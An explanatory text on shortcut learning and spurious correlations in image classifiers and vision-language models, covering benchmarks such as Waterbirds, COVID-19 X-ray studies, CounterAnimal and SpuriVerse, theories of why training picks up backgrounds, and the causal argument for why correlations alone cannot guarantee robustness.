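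Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds using ERM. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

The average accuracy hides the failure because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their shares of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points. When they trained the network with a strong penalty on large weights, the average fell slightly, to 95.7%, while the worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3%. After a single pass through the training data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%.

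Since the experimenters assigned the backgrounds, the birds on land don't differ systematically from those on water in pose, lighting or camera. This isolates the background much better than the camera traps do. Worst-group accuracy can still reflect more than the background. Fifty-six pictures are 5% of about 1,120 waterbirds, so less than a quarter of the training pictures show waterbirds, which can bias a network towards answering "landbird" when a picture is ambiguous. Comparing the same kind of bird in both settings shows the effect of the background more clearly.

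### X-rays from different hospitals

In medical imaging, the way a hospital takes and stores its images can act as the background. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

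The teams had taken X-rays with and without COVID-19 from separate sources. In the version of the dataset that DeGrave and colleagues recreated, the 112,120 X-rays without the disease came from a single hospital in the United States, while the 408 with it came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. A model could therefore label every X-ray in the dataset correctly by using any consistent difference between the two sources.

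The networks did very well on new X-rays from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered two other explanations for the drop. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler models did no better. The other was that the label meant something different in Spain, where it came from laboratory tests, so an X-ray labelled as COVID-19 might show no sign of the disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

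They then looked for the features responsible. Maps of the areas that most influenced the networks' predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. The maps also highlighted the image's edges, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that radiographers use to mark a patient's left or right side. These letters had a different style in each source.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the letter markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Inserting a marker typical of the positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the X-ray also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the way patients were positioned. Each of these edits isolates one feature, whereas in the comparison between hospitals,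 equipment, positioning, annotations and patients may all differ at once.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, where the images with and without the disease came from the same region. This closer match did not solve the problem, and the networks did badly on the original data. Good results at a new hospital would not have proved that a network was detecting disease in the lungs either, because the new data may have the same bias. Patient positioning, for example, differed between images with and without the disease in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it in both.

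*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for specific differences between positive and negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a collection that computer scientists had compiled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Valencian source of DeGrave's Spanish positive X-rays. This result is compatible with DeGrave's because positive and negative X-rays can match in sharpness and contrast but differ in markers or positioning, and because DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish negative X-rays from another archive.

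A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable models for reading COVID-19 images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites this review and names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack.

### CLIP on unusual backgrounds

All these networks trained on at most a few million pictures. CLIP models train on hundreds of millions of captioned images or more, and they can classify a picture without further training. They compare the picture with a sentence for each possible label, such as "A photo of a vulture", and choose the closest match.

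In early tests, the background still mattered. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, tested on Waterbirds, correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Its accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had not trained on the skewed Waterbirds set, so it must have learned the association between birds and backgrounds from its earlier training. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, and its accuracy on spiders against a beach was only about 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

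CounterAnimal tests the same weakness with unedited photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a wildlife-sighting site, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the pictures and selected the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. The test has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

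The model used to choose the test groups recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. Over the whole test, it lost 30.2 percentage points between the easy and hard groups. This drop is inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the groups to make that model fail. The drops of 9.4 to 24.2 points for the other 20 CLIP models in their main comparison are more informative.

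Larger models generally lost less. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned pictures, the drop was 20.0 points for a medium-sized model and 10.6 for the largest. More pictures of the same kind made little difference to the medium-sized model, whose drop was 20.9 points when it was trained on the much smaller LAION-400M.

Networks trained on ImageNet showed smaller drops than CLIP, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to these particular spurious features. This is unsurprising, because the test pictures were chosen using a CLIP model's mistakes, and which kind of model looks better can depend on whose mistakes are used. *From What to How* (2025), which partly used misleading features already known from particular datasets, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

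CounterAnimal may also not isolate the effect of backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that spurious background cues can't be the only cause of the gaps. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded, and a flamingo in flight looks very different from one standing in water. Nobody controlled for such differences, so CounterAnimal tests the background together with pose, distance and lighting, much as the camera traps do.

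*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) supports this doubt by estimating which parts of a picture CLIP's answer depends on. In one CounterAnimal picture, CLIP labelled a jaguar as a cheetah, although its answer depended on the animal. In another, it correctly labelled a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but relied on the surrounding water. Someone looking only at accuracy would take the first result as evidence that CLIP relies on the background and the second as evidence that it doesn't. To avoid this problem, the paper introduces a set of controlled picture variants and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP.

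### Vision-language assistants

Chat assistants that accept pictures answer questions about a whole scene, so anything in it can mislead them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 11,225 errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on multiple-choice questions about real pictures. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day.

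For each remaining question, an image generator produced ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept the question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present. This left 124 questions, each with ten pictures that contained the feature.

They tested 15 models. Seven came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other eight belonged to the Qwen, Llama and LLaVA families. The table shows some of the results. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

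| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |

GPT-4o's low score on the original pictures is expected because the questions were chosen from its own mistakes. The scores of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are better evidence, because neither model was used to select the questions and both still did worse than guessing. This suggests they tended to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o. The gap between misleading and ordinary pictures is harder to interpret, because the ordinary pictures accompany different questions, drawn at random from the same sources, which may be easier.

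The models could often have done better with the same pictures. Prompting GPT-4o to look out for misleading features, describe them and avoid relying on them raised its accuracy on the originals from 16.1% to 41.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two percentage points.

SpuriVerse is only partly a test of backgrounds. In 37% of the questions, the misleading feature is the most conspicuous object in the scene, and in another 33% it is an object that often accompanies the wrong answer. A smaller category covers misleading settings, such as a lake that leads a model to answer that a dry person is wet. The models for which Yang and colleagues report results by category scored below 50% on these questions. All 15 models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the main developers have since released successors.

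More recently, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested how backgrounds affect 35 models, including CLIP, vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches, and older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. They varied how unsuitable the background was, whereas earlier tests mostly compared suitable backgrounds with unsuitable ones. To do this, they removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, used software to fill the holes under human supervision, and inserted objects from 918 classes.

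They needed a measure of how far an object is from a background, and took it from ten existing classifiers. A classifier's last layer has a list of numbers for each class, which we can treat as an arrow u. The distance between classes i and j is

D(i, j) = 1 − cos(angle between uᵢ and uⱼ).

When a network treats two classes as similar, their arrows point in nearly the same direction and the distance between the classes is close to 0. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from the ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Each background was assigned the class of the object that had originally been there.

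Every model's accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. Qu and Xie's 10-point gap for CLIP, on objects pasted into real photographs, lies within this range. The decline remained when Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. Natural scenes caused most of the interference, while accuracy on some scenes with buildings or furniture rose with distance.

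Using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers is somewhat circular. Bersch and colleagues checked for this by using distances from separately trained networks, and found the same decline. But distances based on word meanings, or on a standard hierarchy of concepts, gave differently shaped curves. The result is therefore about similarity between classes as measured by a vision model. A person's idea of an odd setting might not predict the errors as well.

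Using software to fill the holes carries a risk that Xiao and colleagues had deliberately avoided. Such software learns from ordinary pictures, so it might fill a gap in a flower with an insect and put back the clue the experimenter wanted to remove. A person supervising the process should catch obvious cases.

Bersch and colleagues then looked inside one vision transformer to see how it failed. As the background became less suitable, most of the additional errors occurred when few patches gave any sign of the right object. In other errors, the network detected the right object in many patches but still gave the wrong final answer. They raised the accuracy by 5.7 points by giving more weight to the evidence in the patches, although they measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the correction.

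## Why training picks up the background

Papers on spurious features often conflate two situations that have different remedies. In one, the core feature (here, the animal's shape) predicts the label imperfectly, so the background adds information. In the other, the shape always determines the label, so the best possible classifier doesn't need the background. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that many earlier explanations assumed the first situation, although networks also fail in the second.

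### When shape is an imperfect guide

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels are blurred, so a classifier can identify the animal's shape correctly in only 80% of them. The background matches the label in 90% of the training pictures. Half the pictures show cows, and for each animal, shape errors are equally common whether or not the background matches the label. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

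| | Background agrees with label | Background disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape read correctly | 72% | 8% |
| Shape read wrongly | 18% | 2% |

Shape and background indicate the same animal in 74% of the pictures, and that answer is right 97% of the time, which is 72% of all pictures. They conflict in the other 26%, and the background is right in 18% of all pictures and the shape in 8%. The most accurate rule therefore follows the background whenever the two conflict, so it always gives the same answer as the background alone. Its accuracy is 72% + 18% = 90%, compared with 80% for a rule that uses only the shape.

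In a new place, the background might agree with the label in only 10% of the pictures. The background rule, which was best in training, would then score 10%, while the shape rule would still score 80%. The two rules would score the same where the background agrees with the label in 80% of the pictures.

ERM relies on the background here because it minimises average error on the training distribution, where the background is the better guide. A million more photographs of the same kind would not change this, but better information about the animal could. We can weigh each clue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the background and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the shape. The weights of independent clues add up, so two independent readings of the shape that agree would have a combined weight of 2.77, more than that of the background. Colored MNIST, a popular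 test with tinted digits, also has an imperfect core feature, because a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong.

More data can reduce robustness. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high ones. Some images also had a watermark from a set of random patterns specific to each environment. The watermarks helped to predict the label, but a network needed many examples to learn them. The networks relied mainly on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The watermarks are no help in an environment with unfamiliar patterns.

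### Clear shapes and the geometric skew

If every photograph is sharp and the shape always identifies the animal, ERM with unlimited data would learn to use the shape, so the explanation from the blurred pictures no longer applies. To find out why classifiers still use the background, Nagarajan and colleagues designed tasks that should be as easy as possible. The shape determines the label, and the mix of shapes is the same everywhere. The background takes one of two values in training. Among pictures of the same animal, it is unrelated to the details of the shape. The classifier also receives the background as its own number, so it doesn't have to separate the background from the animal.

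They begin with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

h(x) = w_shape · x_shape + w_back · x_back.

A positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". The background value is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Many sets of weights may classify every training picture correctly. The max-margin classifier uses the set with the smallest overall length that scores every training cow at least +1 and every training camel at most −1. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Under certain conditions, it brings a linear classifier towards the max-margin solution if training continues long enough.

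In the simplest version of the task, every cow has a shape value of +1 and every camel has −1. A cow on grass has a score of w_shape + w_back, and a cow on sand has w_shape − w_back. Both scores must be at least 1, so a positive weight on the background would require a shape weight above 1. The smallest weights are therefore 1 for the shape and 0 for the background. This remains true however rare cows on sand are, as long as the training set contains one. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, so this version doesn't reproduce the failure.

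Real cows vary in shape, and this changes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the least cow-like cow on grass has a shape value of 0.2. Cows on sand are rare, so the few in the training set are less likely to include an odd specimen, and the lowest value among them is 1. The values for camels mirror these. A classifier that uses only the shape needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. But a shape weight of 1.67 and a background weight of 0.67 also give both cows a score of 1:

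- on grass, 1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 = 1
- on sand, 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1

The length of these weights is √(1.67² + 0.67²) = 1.8, far below 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. If a cow with a shape value of 0.2 appears on a beach, its score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier calls it a camel, although the shape alone would have given the right answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let r be the length of the shape weights needed to classify the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed to classify all the pictures. They prove that

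1 − 2√r ≤ w_back ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 1/5, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. As exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background changes a score by twice the background weight, so with a weight of 1, a picture's score would fall from 1 to −1. If the exceptions are as hard to classify as the whole set, r is 1 and the upper bound is 0.

The argument depends on larger training sets needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in linear classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They don't explain it, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult examples. They also added a two-valued "background" to the MNIST digits and reversed it at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation between background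 and label in training from none to perfect.

Deep networks are harder to analyse, but Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in them. When they added a line to CIFAR-10 pictures and made its colour match the class only in training, a ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy at test time. The results from the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds are also consistent with the geometric account. In training, the network classified even the rare waterbirds on land correctly, but it often misclassified new ones, as we would expect if it used the background for most pictures and other details to fit the exceptions.

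### Stopping early and the statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, a classifier can retain some reliance on the background because training stops too soon. The version with identical cows and identical camels shows how. Suppose a proportion p of the pictures have the usual background, and write a for the shape weight and b for the background weight. Nagarajan and colleagues use an exponential loss, which gives an average loss of

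p · e^(−a−b) + (1 − p) · e^(−a+b).

Both weights start near zero, so every picture initially has about the same influence. The shape weight grows at a rate of 1 and the background weight at p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If p is 0.9, the background weight grows 80% as fast as the shape weight, although the final solution does not require a background weight.

As training continues, pictures with the usual background have a low loss and little further influence, while the exceptions have more. The two influences balance when b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. The background weight stays near this value while the shape weight continues to grow. Relative to the shape, the background therefore matters less and less, but the shape weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, t:

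b/a ≈ ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 ln t).

The background weight takes about 100,000 units of training time to fall to a tenth of the shape weight, and about six billion to fall to a twentieth. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of this form for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and call the effect a statistical skew.

The remaining weight on the background causes no errors in this small example once the shape weight exceeds 1.10. It could cause errors for an animal with a less distinct shape, or if the background feature took more extreme values at test time.

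To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image. They gave one copy the spurious feature that matched its label and the other the opposite feature. Then they duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates don't affect the max-margin solution, because each new image lies on top of an old one. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. This held on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in tests that changed the strength of the spurious feature as well as its correlation with the label.

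In these easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the background when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure in harder tasks and deep networks, so a deep network may still fail even without the two skews.

### Simplicity bias

In the easy tasks, the shape is as simple to use as the background. In a photograph, though, a patch of green is probably much easier to recognise than a cow seen from an arbitrary angle. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. Researchers had mostly treated this bias as an advantage, because it may help explain why large networks do well on new data from the training distribution.

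Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a task that shows the disadvantage of simplicity bias. Each image has a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class always show a 0 and a car, and images in the other always show a 1 and a truck. A network can tell the classes apart using either half of the image, and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

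Shah and colleagues trained four types of convolutional network on the combined images, and all of them relied on the digits. When they replaced the digits at random, the networks' scores no longer distinguished the classes. Replacing the vehicles at random had essentially no effect. Since both halves always identified the class in training, there were no exceptions from which the networks could have learned which half to rely on.

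Another experiment is more surprising because ignoring the complex features lowered accuracy even on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if its best decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. Their simple feature separates the classes with a single cut-off, but random noise limits its accuracy to 95%. Each complex feature has seven bands that alternate between the classes, and it always identifies the class correctly.

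Networks trained on both kinds of feature classified 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples correctly but only about 95% of the test examples. They relied entirely on the simple feature, even after the experimenters searched for the best training settings. When the experimenters removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The networks trained on both kinds therefore had the capacity and data to learn a perfect rule, so the limits of ERM don't explain their reliance on the simple feature, which must come from the way training searches for a rule.

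Neither combining several networks into an ensemble nor training on inputs altered to cause errors removed the dependence on simple features. Ordinary photographs may not resemble these tasks, however, because Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features tend to be simple. This is plausible for green grass and yellow sand, but telling a bamboo forest from a lake may not be much simpler than telling a gull from a sparrow.

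Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in real data. The paper rigorously defines simplicity bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. Even networks with random, untrained weights tend to compute simple functions, according to a review of earlier work in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). If so, part of the bias comes from the network's design, and a different training procedure might not remove that part.

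### Gradient starvation

A feature that a network learns quickly can also prevent it from learning others. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If m is the score in favour of the correct label, the loss and the strength of a picture's influence on the next adjustment are

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)), influence = 1/(1 + e^m).

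A picture with a score of 0 has an influence of 0.5. If the green background raises a cow picture's score to 5, its influence falls to 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of what it was. The network then learns very little from that picture about what a cow looks like.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the groups, and the network then learned to separate them by horizontal position alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Training for longer, using a different training procedure or adding several common safeguards against overfitting did not bring back the curved boundary.

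They also prove a version of the effect for a network that behaves like a linear model during training. For two features whose learning is coupled, making the stronger one even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the notation of the theorem, where s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂* is the final response to feature 2,

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

If this explanation is right, preventing the network from becoming too confident should help it learn the neglected features. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. They tested a variant on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the network has to identify hair colour and only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. The variant has four settings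 that they tuned separately for the two classes, so careful tuning may explain some of the gain. Even so, the result shows that the training pictures contained enough information for a much better classifier.

Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A program that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right without learning chess, even though the book contains all the information it would need. They think the problem is that the program stops learning once it can follow the arrows, not that it learns to follow them.

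### How many exceptions a network needs

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives theoretical support for these explanations and shows how much depends on the exceptions. It studies a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are long lists of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different, so neither predicts it alone. The third number is the spurious feature, which by itself matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

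Both features grow exponentially early in training, but the spurious one has a large head start and soon determines the network's answers on nearly all examples. As confidence in those answers rises, the training signal for the core feature shrinks exponentially, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions become rare enough as the lists grow longer, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

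Their proof doesn't cover a fixed proportion of exceptions. In simulations with a high enough proportion, some hidden units learned the core feature and the network eventually classified the exceptions correctly. Other units continued to encode the spurious feature. In a simplified model with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the core feature always overtakes the spurious one eventually. It grows at a rate of

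2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported that networks learn a simpler spurious feature first, that this slows the learning of the core feature, and that the spurious feature persists afterwards.

Marty and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much data a network needs before it changes features. They compare learning to compressing the labels of N training examples into as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

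(bits to describe the rule) + N · (average bits per label, given the rule).

A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe, but it leaves more uncertainty about each label. In an invented example, the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 3,000. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background rule leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per picture, while a perfect shape rule leaves none. After about 6,200 pictures, the shape rule has the lower total when the bits for the rule and the remaining uncertainty are added together. If the background agrees 99% of the time, the background rule leaves only 0.08 bits per picture, and the shape rule has the lower total only after about 36,000 pictures. More pictures therefore help when the shape is fully informative, unlike with the blurred photographs.

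Marty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted changeover points and those of actual networks, although the networks changed gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory measures a feature's complexity by how many examples the network needs to learn that feature alone, so "simple" means simple for that network. All the experiments used variations on one digit task and networks that started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex core features easier to learn later, but they did not test this.

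### Networks that encode the animal but underuse it

A network that relies on the background has often learned the animal too, although gradient starvation might suggest otherwise. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

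| Training pictures with the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, and even the network that had no exceptions in its training set recognised the birds almost as well. It failed on ordinary pictures because a misleading background could outweigh the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, much as the clues added up in the blurred-photograph example.

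This points to the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If the list already describes the bird, new weights may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of ordinary ERM networks and replaced the last with one trained on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, though average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The worst-group gains were smaller on two text tasks, at 9 and 15 points. The method needs examples that break the spurious pattern, so someone has to know what the pattern is.

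The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned their bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half always showed a 0 or a 1, and the lower half, which was the core feature, showed another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When 95% or 99% of the training images followed the usual pairing, a network with a new last layer could identify the lower half almost as well as a network trained on the lower half alone.

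When training included no exceptions, the original networks got every example wrong in the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the digits and clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. Shah and colleagues reported the most extreme simplicity bias on the vehicle pictures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that the bias is so extreme. Using a spectral analysis that ranks the components of a trained network by importance, it finds that networks generally respond to the vehicles. Both results could be right, because a network may respond to the vehicles without encoding them well enough to classify them accurately.

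The claim that networks "never learned" the animal is therefore too strong for Waterbirds and for most of these two-part images. But success with a newly trained last layer is weaker evidence of learning than it seems because, as Shah and colleagues note, some features can be partly read even from an untrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues checked that their networks had learned more than an untrained network already provides. The test on grey backgrounds is more direct because it used the original last layer.

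Retraining the last layer isn't always enough. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the standard ResNet-50 classified only 21% of such pictures by shape. Training a new last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. In the theoretical model from *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM is guaranteed to learn features that support a good new last layer only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, which is not the case in the blurred photographs.

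In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared the features learned by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with those learned by methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy. After they retrained the last layer in both cases, ERM's features were about as good as the others. The network's design and pretraining strongly affected the quality of the features.

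The evidence is mixed on whether larger pretrained models have useful information that they fail to use. GPT-4o did better on the original SpuriVerse pictures when the prompt warned it about misleading features, so it must have had some usable information that it wasn't using without the warning. But in Bersch and colleagues' vision transformer, most of the extra errors caused by unsuitable backgrounds occurred when there was little sign of the right object inside the network. Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost.

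## The argument that correlations alone are not enough

Better data and better training might fix many of these failures. Suppose the team had unlimited photographs from its two countries and a training method that always found the most accurate classifier for them. According to a well-known causal argument, the team still couldn't tell from the photographs alone which classifier would work on the coast. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

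1. A distribution shift is an intervention on the process that produces the data.
2. Several causal models can produce the same joint distribution.
3. These models can disagree about the effects of an intervention.
4. Therefore, the joint distribution alone does not determine which predictor will keep working after a shift.

An intervention changes, from outside, how one variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. A causal model describes which variables produce which others, so we can use it to calculate what an intervention would do. The earlier impossibility results relied on photographs that never occur in training, but this argument still applies when training includes any number of examples of every kind of input.

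### Two variables that agree 90% of the time

Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, with both values equally common, and suppose that they agree 90% of the time. For example, X = 1 could mean a green background and Y = 1 a cow. Both are then 1 in 45% of cases and 0 in another 45%, and each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs in 5%.

These figures could arise because X causes Y, with a fair coin setting X and Y copying it with probability 0.9. They could also arise because Y causes X, with the coin setting Y and X copying it with the same probability. Both processes produce the same joint distribution, so no number of observations is enough to distinguish them.

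Now suppose somebody sets X to 1 in every case. If X causes Y, then Y still copies X and equals 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, then X no longer depends on Y, but the coin still sets Y, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.5.

| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Y = 1 when we observe X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that Y = 1 when somebody sets X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
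| Probability that X = 1 when somebody sets Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rule "Y equals X" is right 90% of the time before the intervention. Afterwards, it is still right 90% of the time if X causes Y, but only half the time if Y causes X.

Knowing that X comes before Y would not show that X causes Y, because a hidden third variable could influence both. If a hidden coin sets X, and Y copies the coin with probability 0.9, the joint distribution is again the same, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at 0.5. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the highest grades. Aptitude probably explains both. A model could predict grades well from study time, but it would fail if a school told everybody to study less. More records of the same kind would not reveal this, so knowledge of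 the subject or data from interventions is needed.

The example shows that the training data cannot guarantee that a learned rule will work after the intervention. Ordinary training can still succeed, because if X causes Y, the rule that ERM learns continues to hold.

The premise that shifts are interventions is also not very informative if an intervention can replace any number of a causal model's mechanisms, as Arjovsky and colleagues allow, because we could then describe almost any shift as an intervention. The premise is more informative if most shifts change only a few mechanisms, but that is an empirical claim and may be false in a particular case.

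Selection fits the premise less easily. A photographer who prefers cows in pastures affects which scenes enter the dataset without changing the scenes themselves. We can add a variable to the causal model for whether somebody takes the picture. But looking only at the selected pictures can change the relationship between a label and its causes, even though the mechanism behind the label is the same. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly warn that dividing a dataset into environments by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship that the team wants to find.

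### Pearl's three levels

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The expression do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x, rather than observing that X has that value.

| Level | Activity | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | P(y given x) | Is a customer who buys toothpaste more likely to buy floss? |
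| Intervention | Doing | P(y given do(x)) | What will happen if we double the price? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | P(y if X had been x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but may not be able to answer those above it. A shop can't learn from old sales data what doubling the price will do, because customers may react differently than they did to past price rises. It can find out by running a controlled experiment. But no experiment can show how a particular patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

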